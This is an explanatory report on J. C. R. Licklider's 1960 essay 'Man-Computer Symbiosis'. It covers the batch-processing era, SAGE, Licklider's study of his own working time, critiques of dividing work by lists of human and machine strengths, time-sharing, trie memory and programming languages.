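# J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis": its argument and proposals

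## Computers in the 1950s and Licklider's study of his own working time

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) is an eight-page essay by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He argued that people and computers would soon think through problems together as close partners, with people setting the goals and judging the results while machines did the routine work in between. He expected these partnerships to produce the main intellectual advances for a fairly long time, until machines could think better alone. He called them man-computer symbiosis, after the biological term for two unlike organisms living in close union.

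Few scientists in 1960 could have tried it, because few of them ever sat down at a computer.

### Handing in a job

According to the Computer History Wiki's *Batch processing*, a scientist with a calculation to run put the program and its data into one package, called a job, and gave it to an operator. The operator ran the waiting jobs one after another, a method called batch processing, and the scientist came back for the printed result hours or days later. Awad (1968) drew the steps for newcomers in *Cartoon diagram of a typical mainframe job*. Much computing was still done in batches well into the 1970s.

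In *A Quick Service Computer*, John McCarthy (1959), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that programmers there waited 3 to 36 hours for the results of a run, depending on the state of the machine, the operator's efficiency and the backlog. The delay hurt debugging (finding errors in a new program) most. A programmer might need to look at only 20 of the machine's registers (its storage cells) to find a mistake, but could not list them in advance because the choice of each depended on the values already seen. Checking them one per run would take at least 60 hours, so programmers had the machine print a thousand or so and left most of the printout unread. McCarthy thought that a programmer with a keyboard and quick answers could get programs working about five times faster. He proposed time-sharing, switching one computer rapidly among many users,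 as the only affordable way to provide this.

Licklider made the same complaint with an invented example of a commander who directs a battle by batch processing. The commander states the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The battle is over by the time the commander gets the result, which is 20 feet of printed numbers that provide only an idea for something else to try.

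### SAGE, and a psychologist of hearing

One large exception to this way of working was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the US air defense network of the 1950s, which joined radars, computers and human operators. Licklider had spent years close to it. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own history, SAGE began with the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, after which the Air Force asked MIT for help. A committee under the physicist George Valley found that a low-flying bomber could pass beneath the beams of the country's widely spaced radars. The radars would have to be closer together, with a central computer combining their signals as fast as they came in. Computer makers Valley telephoned thought he was a crackpot. But engineers at MIT were already building Whirlwind, a computer meant to respond in real time. In September 1950 they sent it radar signals over a telephone line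 and watched a passing aircraft appear on its screen.

The finished network linked 23 sites in the United States and Canada. Operators sat at screens, asked the computer about the aircraft on display and labeled them with a light gun, a pointing device aimed at the screen. Hundreds of people used the system at once. Some had too little to do. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* records pencil notes on the backs of console knobs, one of which reads "Don't you feel useless". Licklider later objected that people in SAGE mostly helped the machine. Still, SAGE was one of very few places in the early 1950s where people and a computer worked on the same problem at the same time.

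Licklider came to this work from the psychology of hearing. *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, by his MIT colleague Robert Fano, traces his career from a 1942 doctorate on how the brains of animals respond to tones, through wartime research at Harvard on how well people understand speech over a noisy aircraft radio, to a post at MIT in 1950. There he joined Project Charles, the 1951 study that recommended founding Lincoln Laboratory to build the air defense system. Asked how he got in, he told Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, that the study had needed one psychologist and 20 physicists. At the new laboratory, he and an engineer, Herbert Weiss, set up a group of experimental psychologists and electrical engineers to work out how to present radar and computer information to the people who had to act on it.

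In his own research, Licklider still used analog computers, which represent quantities by continuously varying voltages, to model hearing and the brain. By the mid-1950s he had decided that they could not do what he wanted. Wesley Clark, who designed Lincoln Laboratory's experimental TX computers, urged him to spend a couple of hours a day at one. In 1957 Licklider left MIT for Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics consulting firm of about 40 people that agreed to buy him a digital computer.

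The first computer, a Librascope LGP-30, was a disappointment. Licklider ran a model on it that his analog equipment solved 30 times a second, and the run took two and a half days and contained errors. BBN did not get the prototype of the PDP-1 until 1959. This was a small computer with a screen, and he and his colleagues wrote and ran programs directly at its console. So when he timed his own working day in 1957, he had seen what direct use of a computer was like but could hardly use one that way himself.

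### Two drafts

Licklider's typescript "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking" is dated 20 August 1957. He wrote it for a special study by the National Academy of Sciences and the Air Force's research command. He kept SAGE's general plan of linked centers with people at screens, but his centers were meant to "improve the quality or efficiency of scientific and technical thinking". Each center would have a large computer with a very extensive memory. Several people would use the computer at once, and telecommunication lines would connect the centers for related fields. Users would type, write on a flat surface with a stylus, enter curves and graphs, and talk into microphones. Speech input was the feature furthest beyond the technology of the time.

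He also listed the people such a system would need: scientists, engineers and other "thinkers", programmers, maintenance staff, and what he called impedance matchers, who would help the thinkers operate the equipment. The term comes from electronics, where engineers match two circuits so that a signal passes well between them. In 1957 he still expected thinkers to need an intermediary to use the machine.

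The earliest known document to use the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" dates from November 1958, when Licklider gave part of an oral report to the Air Force for a committee on the roles of men in its future systems. He opened with a joke in which the President presses a golden button, wheels whir, lights flash, and the computer announces that it is glad he asked that question. Licklider told his audience not to expect anything like this soon, because it would take 10 to 20 years before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. He said "we have been referring to it" as man-computer symbiosis, so the committee had probably been using the name for some months.

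The journal's editors received the manuscript on 13 January 1960 and a revision five days later. Licklider credited an Air Force contract with most of the support for the background work. He was writing for engineers who had no reason to take for granted that bringing computers into people's thinking would improve it in an important way. He conceded that this premise "may require justification" and offered a study of his own working time to support it.

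### Keeping track of one moderately technical person

Licklider searched the large literature on thinking and invention for a study of mental work comparable to a time-and-motion study, in which factory engineers time each step of a worker's task. He found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what "one moderately technical person" did during the hours that person regarded as work. He used himself as the subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate.

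Licklider first found that he spent most of his time keeping records. Recording everything in the detail he had planned would have led to an infinite regress, because he would also have had to record the act of recording, so he kept less detailed records.

Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, to make a decision or to learn something he needed to know. Finding information took much longer than digesting it. He spent hours plotting graphs and other hours telling an assistant how to plot them. When the graphs were finished, he saw the relations in them immediately.

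His best example comes from his own field, where he needed to compare six experiments on how the intelligibility of speech depends on the speech-to-noise ratio. No two experimenters had defined or measured that ratio the same way. He spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then he needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

Licklider also admitted that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on "clerical feasibility, not intellectual capability". In other words, he had been passing over questions he could answer because the preparation would take too long. This admission may matter more than the percentage. He hoped his case was not typical but feared that it was.

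Thirty years later Licklider told Aspray and Norberg a similar story. Jerry Elkind, a graduate student under his supervision, had run experiments on manual tracking, in which people follow a moving target with a hand control. Elkind was sure there were relationships in his data, but the graphs filled a stack of paper that nobody could see all at once. The two men marked every data point with a heavy blob and took the sheets to the Sloan building, where Licklider had an office off a mezzanine. They diverted the foot traffic and laid a hundred or so graphs on the floor below. From above, the pattern was obvious. The story supports the general claim that long preparation comes before quick insight, but it is not evidence for the figure of 85 per cent, and people tend to remember the occasions when an answer came suddenly.

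### How much the 85 per cent can bear

Licklider's 85 per cent figure does not show a great deal. He published no log, list of categories or total of hours, so nobody can recompute it. He was also observing himself, and by the end of that summer he was writing a proposal for machines that would take over the work he was counting. Fano later called the analysis "detailed and lengthy", but Licklider's own heading for it was "preliminary and informal". Fano also described the 85 per cent as routine clerical or mechanical work. Licklider did say that his time went mainly on clerical things, but the 85 per cent covers everything that put him in a position to think, which is a wider and vaguer class. In the case of the six experiments, for example, somebody had to understand what each experimenter meant by noise before converting anything, which required acoustics as much as arithmetic.

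At about the same time, Halbert and Ackoff were measuring working time with a far better method, reported in *An Operations Research Study of the Dissemination of Scientific Information* (1959). They avoided the regress by having other people do the recording. They sampled chemists from U.S. metropolitan areas and trained a local observer for each group. The observer walked round at two random times a day for nine working days and noted what each chemist was doing. The share of observations in a category estimates the share of time chemists spend on it, and the study takes almost none of the chemists' time. Halbert and Ackoff collected about 25,000 observations of some 1,500 chemists, and their first results used the roughly 18,000 observations from industry.

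| Activity | Examples of what counted | Average share of time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific communication | technical talk, reading and writing | 33.4 |
| Equipment use | titrating, taking readings | 23.4 |
| Business communication | staff meetings, prices, deliveries | 10.4 |
| Personal and social | coffee, private calls | 9.8 |
| Data treatment | calculating, drawing graphs | 6.4 |
| Equipment set-up | calibrating, bending tubing | 6.2 |
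| Thinking or planning alone | working out an idea, designing an experiment | 6.0 |
| Miscellaneous | walking the halls, waiting | 4.4 |

With 18,000 independent observations, chance would typically shift a share of 6 per cent by about 0.2 of a percentage point. The real margin of error is wider because the observations were not fully independent. Halbert and Ackoff found that chemists in a group tended to do the same things at the same time.

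The 6 per cent for solitary thinking supports Licklider less strongly than it seems to, because the table covers the whole working day, including coffee breaks, while his figure covers only time he counted as thinking. A rough way to make the two more comparable is to keep only scientific communication, data treatment and thinking alone. Thinking alone then makes up 13 per cent of the time and the other two make up 87 per cent, close to Licklider's 85. But if general discussion also counts as thinking, since many people think best by arguing, the 87 falls to 64. These calculations are not Halbert and Ackoff's. Reclassifying that one category changes the result by more than 20 points, and Licklider never said how he classified his own time.

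The line for data treatment is more damaging, because Licklider complained most about calculating and plotting, and the chemists spent only about one hour in sixteen on them. Most of their other work apart from thinking was talking, reading and writing, which no computer of 1960 was going to take over. The share of time spent on data treatment ranged from nothing to 31.6 per cent across the groups, though some groups had as few as five chemists and part of that spread must be chance. Licklider, a psychologist comparing other people's curves, may well have belonged near the top of the range. His account would then be fair evidence about work like his own, but would not generalize well to technical thinking as a whole.

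### What a faster machine would save

Licklider said that a good partnership would greatly improve thinking, and he did not say by how much. The arithmetic that follows is added here and is not his. Let *p* be the share of a job that is preparation, and suppose a machine does all of that preparation *k* times faster while the person thinks at the old speed. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

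If *p*, the share of time spent on preparation, is 85 per cent, a 60-minute job consists of 51 minutes of preparation and 9 of thinking. A machine that does the preparation ten times faster cuts the 51 minutes to 5.1, so the whole job takes 14.1 minutes and is about 4.3 times faster. Even if the preparation took no time, the 9 minutes of thinking would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 60/9, or about 6.7. Computer engineers later called this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

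The speedup depends heavily on *p*, the share of time spent on preparation. If half the time is preparation, the same machine makes the job 1.8 times faster, and no machine can make it more than twice as fast. If a machine took over only the chemists' data treatment, their working day would go about 6 per cent faster. The formula also assumes that telling the machine what to do takes no time, but Licklider had spent hours instructing an assistant. Under batch processing, writing and debugging a program for a single set of graphs could easily have used up all the time saved.

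On the other hand, the formula assumes a fixed list of jobs. Halbert and Ackoff assumed that more time for research would produce more science, but not that twice the time would produce twice as much. Licklider's remark about clerical feasibility suggests where some of the extra science might come from. A scientist who needs several hours to put six experiments on a common scale will not attempt sixty. If the conversion takes a minute, the scientist can compare all sixty and find an answer they would otherwise never have looked for. A ratio of old time to new time can't measure that gain, because the scientist would not have done the job before.

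## The essay's argument for a partnership between people and computers

Licklider begins with the fig tree, which, he writes, is pollinated only by a wasp called *Blastophaga*. The wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the insect depends on the tree for food, and the tree depends on the insect to reproduce. He uses a dictionary definition of symbiosis, "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms". That definition would also fit a parasite and its host. The idea that both sides gain comes from the fig and the wasp, which he calls "a productive and thriving partnership".

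Licklider's comparison with the fig tree and the wasp suits his main purpose, which was to describe two unlike partners that each supply something the other lacks. It fits less well on need, because he says neither the tree nor the wasp can manage alone, whereas people had long been thinking without computers. He also never says what the computer gains from the partnership. And he expected the partnership between people and computers to end, while the one between the fig tree and the wasp is not expected to.

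### Between extended people and automatic machines

J. D. North used the phrase "mechanically extended man" in a 1954 paper from the English aircraft maker Boulton Paul. Licklider applied it to the older man-machine systems, in which a person supplied the initiative, direction, integration and criterion. The machine extended first the arm, as a crane does, and then the eye, as a telescope does. Licklider argued that such a system could not be a symbiosis because it contained only one kind of organism.

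Some newer systems had the opposite fault. Their designers had tried to automate everything, had failed at part of it, and had put people in to do the rest. Licklider called these semi-automatic systems and suggested that North might call them "humanly extended machines". He did not name SAGE at this point in the essay, but in his 1958 oral report to the Air Force he had said that its designers meant it to be very largely automatic and brought in its many operators mainly for tasks that proved impracticable for the computer.

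Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls this way of dividing work leftover allocation. Designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to the operators. Operators may then be unsure which functions are theirs, and their jobs may not be satisfying. The notes penciled on SAGE's console knobs suggest similar problems.

Licklider placed man-computer symbiosis between mechanically extended man and artificial intelligence, where the machine does the thinking alone. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions people then considered their own. Gelernter's program for the IBM 704 computer already proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, and made similar mistakes. Licklider cited a dozen more works on programs that could rival people in restricted areas such as chess, and thought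 the "general problem solver" of Newell, Simon and Shaw might remove some of the restrictions. He therefore conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and limited his argument to the years before then.

### Five years to build it and 15 to use it

An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980, 20 years after the essay. Licklider allowed five of those years for developing the partnership and 15 for using it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". If development took five years, the period of use would end between 1975 and 2465.

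Licklider's case for starting work needs only the lower end of this range, which is too wide to be much of a forecast. Five years of development for ten years of use would still be worthwhile if those ten years were, as he expected, "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind". It would not be worthwhile if machines learned to think well alone before the partnership was ready, or very soon after. Licklider did not consider that case, but the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland later raised a similar objection.

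The year 1980 is also an odd place to end the interim. The study group was estimating when machines alone would do much useful thinking, but Licklider needed the date when they would do it better than people and computers together, which could be a good deal later. Even if the study group was right about 1980, people and computers together might still have produced more of the main advances after that year, and the interim would then have continued.

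### Finding the question, and finding it in time

Computers in 1960 followed procedures written in advance. They could branch according to intermediate results, but the programmer had to foresee every branch. If an unforeseen case arose, the whole process stopped until somebody extended the program. Licklider granted that having to plan in advance was sometimes no great disadvantage, and he repeated the common remark that programming forces people to think clearly. He wrote that anyone who can think a problem through in advance does not need symbiosis with a computer.

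Licklider's first aim was for computers to take part in formulative thinking, which means working out what the problem is, as opposed to solving a problem already stated. For problems that are possible but very hard to think through in advance, he recommended trial and error guided by intuition, with the computer turning up flaws in the reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution. He also made the much stronger claim that nobody can formulate some problems at all without a computer's help. He supported this only with a remark he attributed to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that the question is "What is the question?" Elkind's tracking data come close to being an example, but Elkind and Licklider found the pattern in them without a computer.

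The second aim was to bring computers into thinking that has to keep up with events. Licklider illustrated this with a commander who tries to direct a battle by batch processing. The computer runs for less than six minutes in roughly a week, and nearly all the delay comes before it starts, so a faster computer would have made no difference.

Licklider called the two aims closely related, and his battle example makes it fairly clear why. The commander learns from the printout only what to ask next, as a scientist might from a first graph, and asking it will take another week. Licklider wanted people to be able to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

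### Who does what

Licklider's study of his own working time had persuaded him that machines could do most of the preparation for thinking. To argue that people and machines would also complement each other, he compared their abilities. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", using engineers' terms for a channel that carries little information per second and garbles some of it, but noted that their nervous systems do many things at once. He described computers as very fast and accurate, but limited to one or a few elementary operations at a time. People also change their plans when they learn something new, while computers follow their programs.

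People and computers also use different kinds of language. Human languages have 20 to 60 elementary symbols and a good deal of redundancy, so a listener who misses a sound can usually still make out the word. Computer languages usually have two symbols and no redundancy, so one wrong symbol can change an instruction. Licklider warned that general statements about either side were hazardous and that the abilities of computers were increasing almost daily, but he thought the contrast was essentially valid and divided the work accordingly. He listed the tasks for people and computers separately, and this report pairs them in the rows below.

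| People | Computers |
|---|---|
| Set the goals and supply the motivation | Carry out the routine clerical work between decisions |
| Form hypotheses | Turn hypotheses into models and test them against data |
| Think of mechanisms, procedures and models | Simulate the mechanisms and models, carry out the procedures, display the results |
| Ask questions | Answer them |
| Remember roughly who did relevant work, when, and where it might have appeared | Transform data, interpolate, extrapolate, plot graphs |
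| Define the criteria and judge the results | Make elementary statistical evaluations of proposed actions where there is enough basis for them |
| Handle very improbable situations and fill gaps in the program | Do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a secondary role |

An invented example shows how the division might work for his six experiments on speech in noise. A researcher guesses that the six curves would coincide if everyone had measured noise in the same way, and indicates roughly which data to use. The computer presents some candidates, and the researcher approves the right ones. The computer then converts the figures and plots the curves, and five of the six coincide. The researcher remembers that the sixth experimenter used trained listeners, suggests a correction for that, and asks for another plot. Nobody could have programmed this second request in advance, because it came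 from looking at the first plot.

Licklider gave a reason for leaving very improbable situations to people. Each one is unlikely, but there are so many of them that their probabilities often add up to something too large to neglect. Suppose that a thousand different things can go wrong independently, each with a chance of one in a thousand on a given day. The chance that at least one of them happens that day is

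1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. A programmer is unlikely to have written a routine for every one of the thousand, so on most days somebody has to improvise.

The left-hand column is surprisingly close to North's mechanically extended man, in which a person also supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion. Licklider's computer has "a clearly secondary status" even in diagnosis and pattern-matching. If his partnership is a different kind of system, the difference must lie in what the person gets back from the machine. Someone whose model fails to fit the data has a very good reason to doubt the plan, which a crane driver doesn't get from using a crane. That seems enough to separate the two kinds of system, and it also makes the computer more like an excellent research assistant than like the wasp.

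Licklider qualified the division in two ways. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which leaves open who would set them afterwards. He also expected the contributions of people and computers often to blend so completely that they would be hard to separate. For instance, a person and a computer might both find relevant precedents for a decision, and the computer might then suggest the action the person already favored. He said this was not far-fetched, because theorem-proving programs already found precedents and SAGE suggested courses of action.

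In 1988 Licklider described the division of work between people and computers to Aspray and Norberg as "mainly heuristic versus algorithmic". An algorithm is a procedure that somebody can write out in full, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works. This test differs slightly from the essay's because it depends on whether anyone can specify a job exactly, rather than on whether people or machines are better at it today. The boundary moves each time a programmer works out how to specify something new.

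### The objection to dividing work by lists

Psychologists had made such comparisons before. In the best-known example, Paul Fitts and nine colleagues considered in 1951 how to divide air traffic control between people and machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint their 11 statements. According to these, people were then better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and with controlled force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

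Licklider did not cite the Fitts list, but his comparison mostly agrees with it, except on the last item. He thought that people worked in parallel and that computers were limited to a few operations at a time.

Jordan attacked such lists in 1963. De Winter and Dodou report that Jordan accepted the facts in them but objected to the comparison itself. Jordan argued that if engineers describe a person in the same terms as a machine, they can always hope to build a machine that does better, and they eventually try to design the person out of the system. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's later summary of Jordan's position, which was to discard the comparison, keep the facts, and treat people and machines as complementary.

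Licklider had already come close to Jordan's view. He compared people and computers, but concluded from their differences that each could supplement the other. However, he had no answer to Jordan's worry about replacement. He agreed that machines would probably replace people in most kinds of thinking, and hoped for 15 good years of partnership before that happened.

Dekker and Woods (2002) made a more damaging criticism in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that a list of who does what misses the most important effects of automation, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They rejected the idea that either side has fixed strengths and weaknesses, and wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines get along.

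Licklider addressed the last point in his caveats. He knew that the abilities of computers were changing, and he assigned people the job of setting goals only for the early years. He was more explicit in his unpublished typescript of 1957, where he saw "little reason to restrict either the man or the machine" to the area that at first appeared to be its own.

Licklider's caveats do little to support the rest of his argument. His two lists describe his own work in 1957, with a machine doing part of it. A scientist who spends hours converting other people's measurements learns what each experimenter meant by noise. If a computer converts them in a minute, the scientist may never learn this but must still judge whether the resulting curves are right. Licklider did expect thinking to change, since he hoped that the partners would "think as no human brain has ever thought", but he did not consider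 what people might lose by it.

Fitts and his colleagues had been more careful about this. In 1951, as de Winter and Dodou point out, they warned that a pilot who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose the skill of landing by hand. They also urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. The concern applies directly to Licklider's plan to leave rare events to people, but it is a bigger problem for a semi-automatic system than for his partnership, in which the person directs the work throughout and should understand the situation when something unusual happens. Fitts and his colleagues recommended active roles for people for much the same reason.

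Licklider also did not discuss who would decide when a task should pass between person and computer. Inagaki notes that even where people are generally better at a task, they get tired or run short of time. Airline pilots often hand navigation over to the automation while cruising and may take part of it back for the descent.

De Winter and Dodou defend the lists, arguing that theories of complementarity and teamwork offer engineers no explicit way to decide whether to automate a particular function. Fitts later called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading", but they think it still captures the main regularity in what people automate. Their defense fits Licklider fairly well, because his right-hand column showed what to build in 1960, which general advice to make people and computers get along would not have done. The column was a useful specification for the first machines, but it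 left out much of how people would work once they had them.

### How seriously to take the concession to AI

Readers can take Licklider's concession to artificial intelligence as a tactical move or as a real forecast. His wording gives some support to the tactical reading, since he wrote that it seemed "worthwhile to avoid argument" with enthusiasts for the field and so granted them the distant future. He also had something to gain, because many designers of military systems aimed for full automation, and by 1961 artificial intelligence and man-computer symbiosis were competing for Air Force research money. The concession gave up nothing he needed and set his own program apart as the practical one.

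Most of the other evidence suggests that he meant it. Before mentioning any argument, Licklider had already said in his own voice that machines might outdo the brain. His full phrase is "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". "Other" could mean people besides the researchers he had just cited, but it more naturally means that he was an enthusiast himself. Later in the essay he wrote that computers would clearly, eventually, devise and simplify their own procedures for achieving stated goals. In the 1957 typescript he wanted researchers to explore artificial intelligence because a machine developed "in part in man's image" would be easier to work with. In a 1961 draft report for the Air Force's scientific advisers, he recommended money for both programs.

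Licklider himself thought it "entirely possible" that machines would one day dominate thinking. To avoid an argument, he conceded that they would, but this added certainty was probably tactical. He doubted that it would happen soon, as his 1958 joke about the President and the golden button had already shown.

Gardner Campbell's blog post *J. C. R. Icarus* treats the forecast as genuine but hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If the human part of the work is finding problems and deciding what matters, Campbell asks, did Licklider think computers would become better at that too? The phrase "at least in the early years" removes the outright contradiction, since it has people setting the goals only for a time, but it does not answer Campbell's question. A machine that devises procedures for stated goals still needs somebody to state them, and Licklider never explained how a machine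 might come to set goals or form hypotheses of its own.

Licklider expressed no alarm about machines outdoing people at thinking. He did not discuss any dangers, ask who would control the machines, or say what people would do after the interim period of partnership. Even in his battle example, the only problem he raised with the computer was that its answer would come too late.

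## The computers, languages and displays the partnership required

The computer Licklider had in mind was not for sale in 1960, and its programs had not been written. The last and longest part of his essay covers five obstacles: the cost of computer time, the price of memory, the difficulty of finding anything in that memory, the language people use to instruct a computer, and the devices through which people and computers communicate.

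### Sharing one fast computer

Licklider considered any large computer of the day "too fast and too costly" for thinking with one person. Someone who studies a graph for half a minute before asking for another leaves the machine idle. He proposed time-sharing, so that the computer could work for other people during such pauses.

Suppose a user thinks for 30 seconds and then types a request that needs half a second of computing. The computer stores each character as it arrives, which interrupts its other work only for a moment. When the request is complete, the computer sets aside the program it was running, records where it stopped, and runs this user's program. Half a second later it displays the answer and switches to the next user in line. If somebody asks for a long calculation, the computer does a piece of it, serves the others, and comes back to it. The first user has occupied the machine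 for 0.5 seconds out of 30.5, or 1.6 per cent of the time. Ignoring overhead, the number of such users it could serve is

30.5 / 0.5 = 61

In practice people don't take turns so neatly. If thinking and computing times vary randomly around these averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 3 seconds with 60 users and just under 1 second with 30. Licklider gave no such figures himself. The computer also has to keep moving programs in and out of its main memory, which could add a large overhead. In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing*, McCarthy (1983) wrote that the main technical error in his early ideas was underestimating the computer capacity needed. He added that neither he nor anyone else yet understood where all the computer time went.

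A small computer for each person would have avoided the queue, but small computers were poor value. Christopher Strachey estimated in *Time sharing in large fast computers*, a paper he gave in Paris in 1959, that a machine a thousand times as fast as another would probably cost no more than fifty times as much. Each operation on the fast machine would cost a twentieth as much, provided its owners could keep it busy.

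Working at a keyboard also needed less computing than one might expect. The complaint about 36-hour waits at MIT comes from a memo by McCarthy (1959), *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709*. He calculated that an average debugging run took 3 minutes, long enough to execute each of a program's 500 instructions 14,000 times. A programmer stepping through the program to find the error would usually execute each instruction at most ten times. Most of the 3 minutes was spent converting numbers from one notation to another and reading and writing tape and cards. McCarthy wanted to cut the wait to about a second for some purposes, and he also expected to save machine time.

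The computer also had to keep users' programs apart, since many of them would contain errors. Licklider mentioned only that arrangements existed to stop users from "clobbering" one another's programs. In the arrangement Strachey described, a permanent control program, the Director, gives each program its own block of memory and puts the block's limits in two special registers. The machine checks every address the program uses against those limits and reports an error if the address lies outside them. Only the Director can change the limits, so a faulty program cannot enlarge its own block. McCarthy proposed an alarm clock to interrupt programs that never finish.

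Several people thought of time-sharing in the 1950s, but they meant different things by it. Licklider's 1957 typescript described several people operating one computer "on a time-sharing basis". McCarthy remembered having the idea around 1955. He wanted each user to be able to behave as though in sole control of a computer, and he explained this to Licklider at BBN around 1960. Strachey mainly wanted to keep a fast machine busy by holding several programs in it at once. His design ran up to four programs, with only one programmer checking a program at a console, though he wrote that each operator would seem to have a separate, smaller and slower machine, which sounds much like McCarthy's definition.

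Strachey's later remarks do not settle the matter. In a 1974 letter that McCarthy kept with the memo, Strachey wrote that he had not envisaged the kind of console system people by then called time-sharing. Yet in a comment quoted in the catalog of his papers, he called his paper probably the earliest on time-sharing and multi-programming "as we now know them". Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that "a young Britisher" at a meeting in Paris was probably the first to write about the idea, and that he himself had probably first heard of it there. But Licklider's own typescript is two years older than Strachey's paper. Licklider seems to have been among the first to write the idea down, and McCarthy did more to work out what a computer would need to implement it.

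### The thinking center

Time-sharing led Licklider to propose a "thinking center," which he thought could exist in 10 or 15 years. It would combine the functions of a library, better ways of storing and finding information, and the tools for thinking he had described. High-capacity lines would connect such centers to one another, and leased wires would connect them to individual users. Since he allowed only five years for developing the partnership, he must have expected people to start with something more modest.

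Licklider also expected users of the centers to divide the cost of "gigantic memories" and sophisticated programs. If a memory cost $10 million, for example, a thousand users would pay $10,000 each, and every user could consult all of it. Sharing would therefore have an advantage even if everyone could afford a small processor of their own. Licklider did not say who would own the centers, how they would charge, or who would decide what went into them.

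### Memory at a dollar a bit

Licklider wrote that storing any appreciable part of a technical literature would take billions of bits and, "unless things change markedly", billions of dollars, or very roughly a dollar a bit. At that price, a 300-page book with 2,000 characters on a page and 6 bits for each character would take 3.6 million bits and cost $3.6 million to store. A million bits would hold a little over a quarter of that book. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that when McCarthy wanted a memory of about that size for MIT, the people in charge thought it preposterous.

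Licklider therefore left books on paper. The computer might store quantitative results and reference citations, which are the easiest parts of the literature to condense, and he hoped it would help people find, deliver and return the books. He also admired books as equipment and called them "among the most beautifully engineered, and human-engineered, components in existence". The compromise suited his own work fairly well. The calculations for the six experiments on speech in noise had taken him hours. A computer that held only the experiments' numbers could have done most of them, though each experimenter's explanation of what counted as noise would have stayed on paper.

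Licklider expected much of the memory to be permanent, in two forms. The computer could write once to what he called indelible memory and read it back indefinitely. It could not erase an entry, only cross it out by turning every 0 into a 1. Published memory would arrive with its contents already organized, like a printed book, and the computer could only read it. Both would be more compact than the magnetic memories then in use, and much cheaper. Strachey had similarly thought that the non-erasable store he wanted for his Director would be relatively cheap and easy to build. He expected it to deliver a word in a fifth of a microsecond, against one or two microseconds for ordinary main memory. Strachey's store would hold only 1,000 to 4,000 words, however, and Licklider conceded that selecting the right item in a large store would be the main engineering problem.

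### Finding an item by its name

A memory of billions of bits is of little use if people have to search it from beginning to end, so Licklider wanted them to be able to retrieve information much faster, by name or by pattern. He said little about patterns, but he described a scheme for retrieval by name called trie memory, which his BBN colleague Edward Fredkin had invented. According to the dictionary entry on tries by PEB, the word comes from "retrieval" and is pronounced "tree".

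A trie stores the shared beginnings of words only once. The words "man", "mane" and "map" take 10 characters when stored separately, but a trie needs only five (m, a, n, e and p). A trie is made of small blocks of memory called registers, each with a cell for every letter of the alphabet. A cell in use holds the address of the next register. A marker shows where a word ends and is followed by directions to the information stored under that word.

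| Register | Letters read so far | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | m: go to register 2 |
| 2 | m | a: go to register 3 |
| 3 | ma | n: go to register 4; p: go to register 6 |
| 4 | man | end of "man"; e: go to register 5 |
| 5 | mane | end of "mane" |
| 6 | map | end of "map" |

To find "mane", the computer starts at register 1 and follows m, a, n and e to register 5, where it finds the end marker. To add "mat", it would put an address in the t cell of register 3 and start one new register.

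The example also shows why Licklider called the scheme inefficient for small memories. Each of the six registers has 26 letter cells and a place for an end marker, which makes 162 places in all. The three words use only eight of them, five for addresses and three for end markers. As more words go in, they fill places that already exist. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that Fredkin tested this with an eight-hour simulation on a large IBM computer at Lincoln Laboratory, which showed that the method became efficient once the memory was big enough. The laboratory granted another eight hours, but Fredkin forgot to change the starting point of the program's random numbers, so the second run produced the same figures as the first.

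Licklider listed six attractive features of trie memory:

- Retrieval is very simple, because each character leads directly to the next register.
- Names that begin alike share the storage for their common beginning.
- Names can have different lengths, which nobody has to specify in advance.
- A name takes up no room until somebody stores it.
- Whatever is stored under one name can serve as the name of something else. A person could enter "matrix multiplication" and get the whole program for doing it.
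- A failed search can still help. Someone who finds no citation for "Egan, J. P." can go back a step or two and pick up "Egan, James".

The fourth point needs a qualification, because every new register adds a full row of mostly empty cells. Searching item by item is also a weak baseline. In a list of a million names it takes 500,000 comparisons on average, but if the list is in alphabetical order, a computer can halve the remaining part at each step and find any name in about 20. The trie's advantage over an ordered list is that it can take new entries without moving the old ones. Its last feature probably mattered most to Licklider, who expected people to remember only roughly who had done a piece of work, and when.

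### Goals and courses

Licklider thought the gap between human and computer languages might be "the most serious obstacle to true symbiosis". He was encouraged by FORTRAN and ALGOL, which let people write formulas in something like the usual notation for the computer to translate into its own instructions. But a FORTRAN program still had to give every step in order. Licklider argued that such instructions specify courses, or the steps to follow, whereas people give one another goals. A person is told what to achieve, why it matters and how to tell when it is done, and works out the steps alone.

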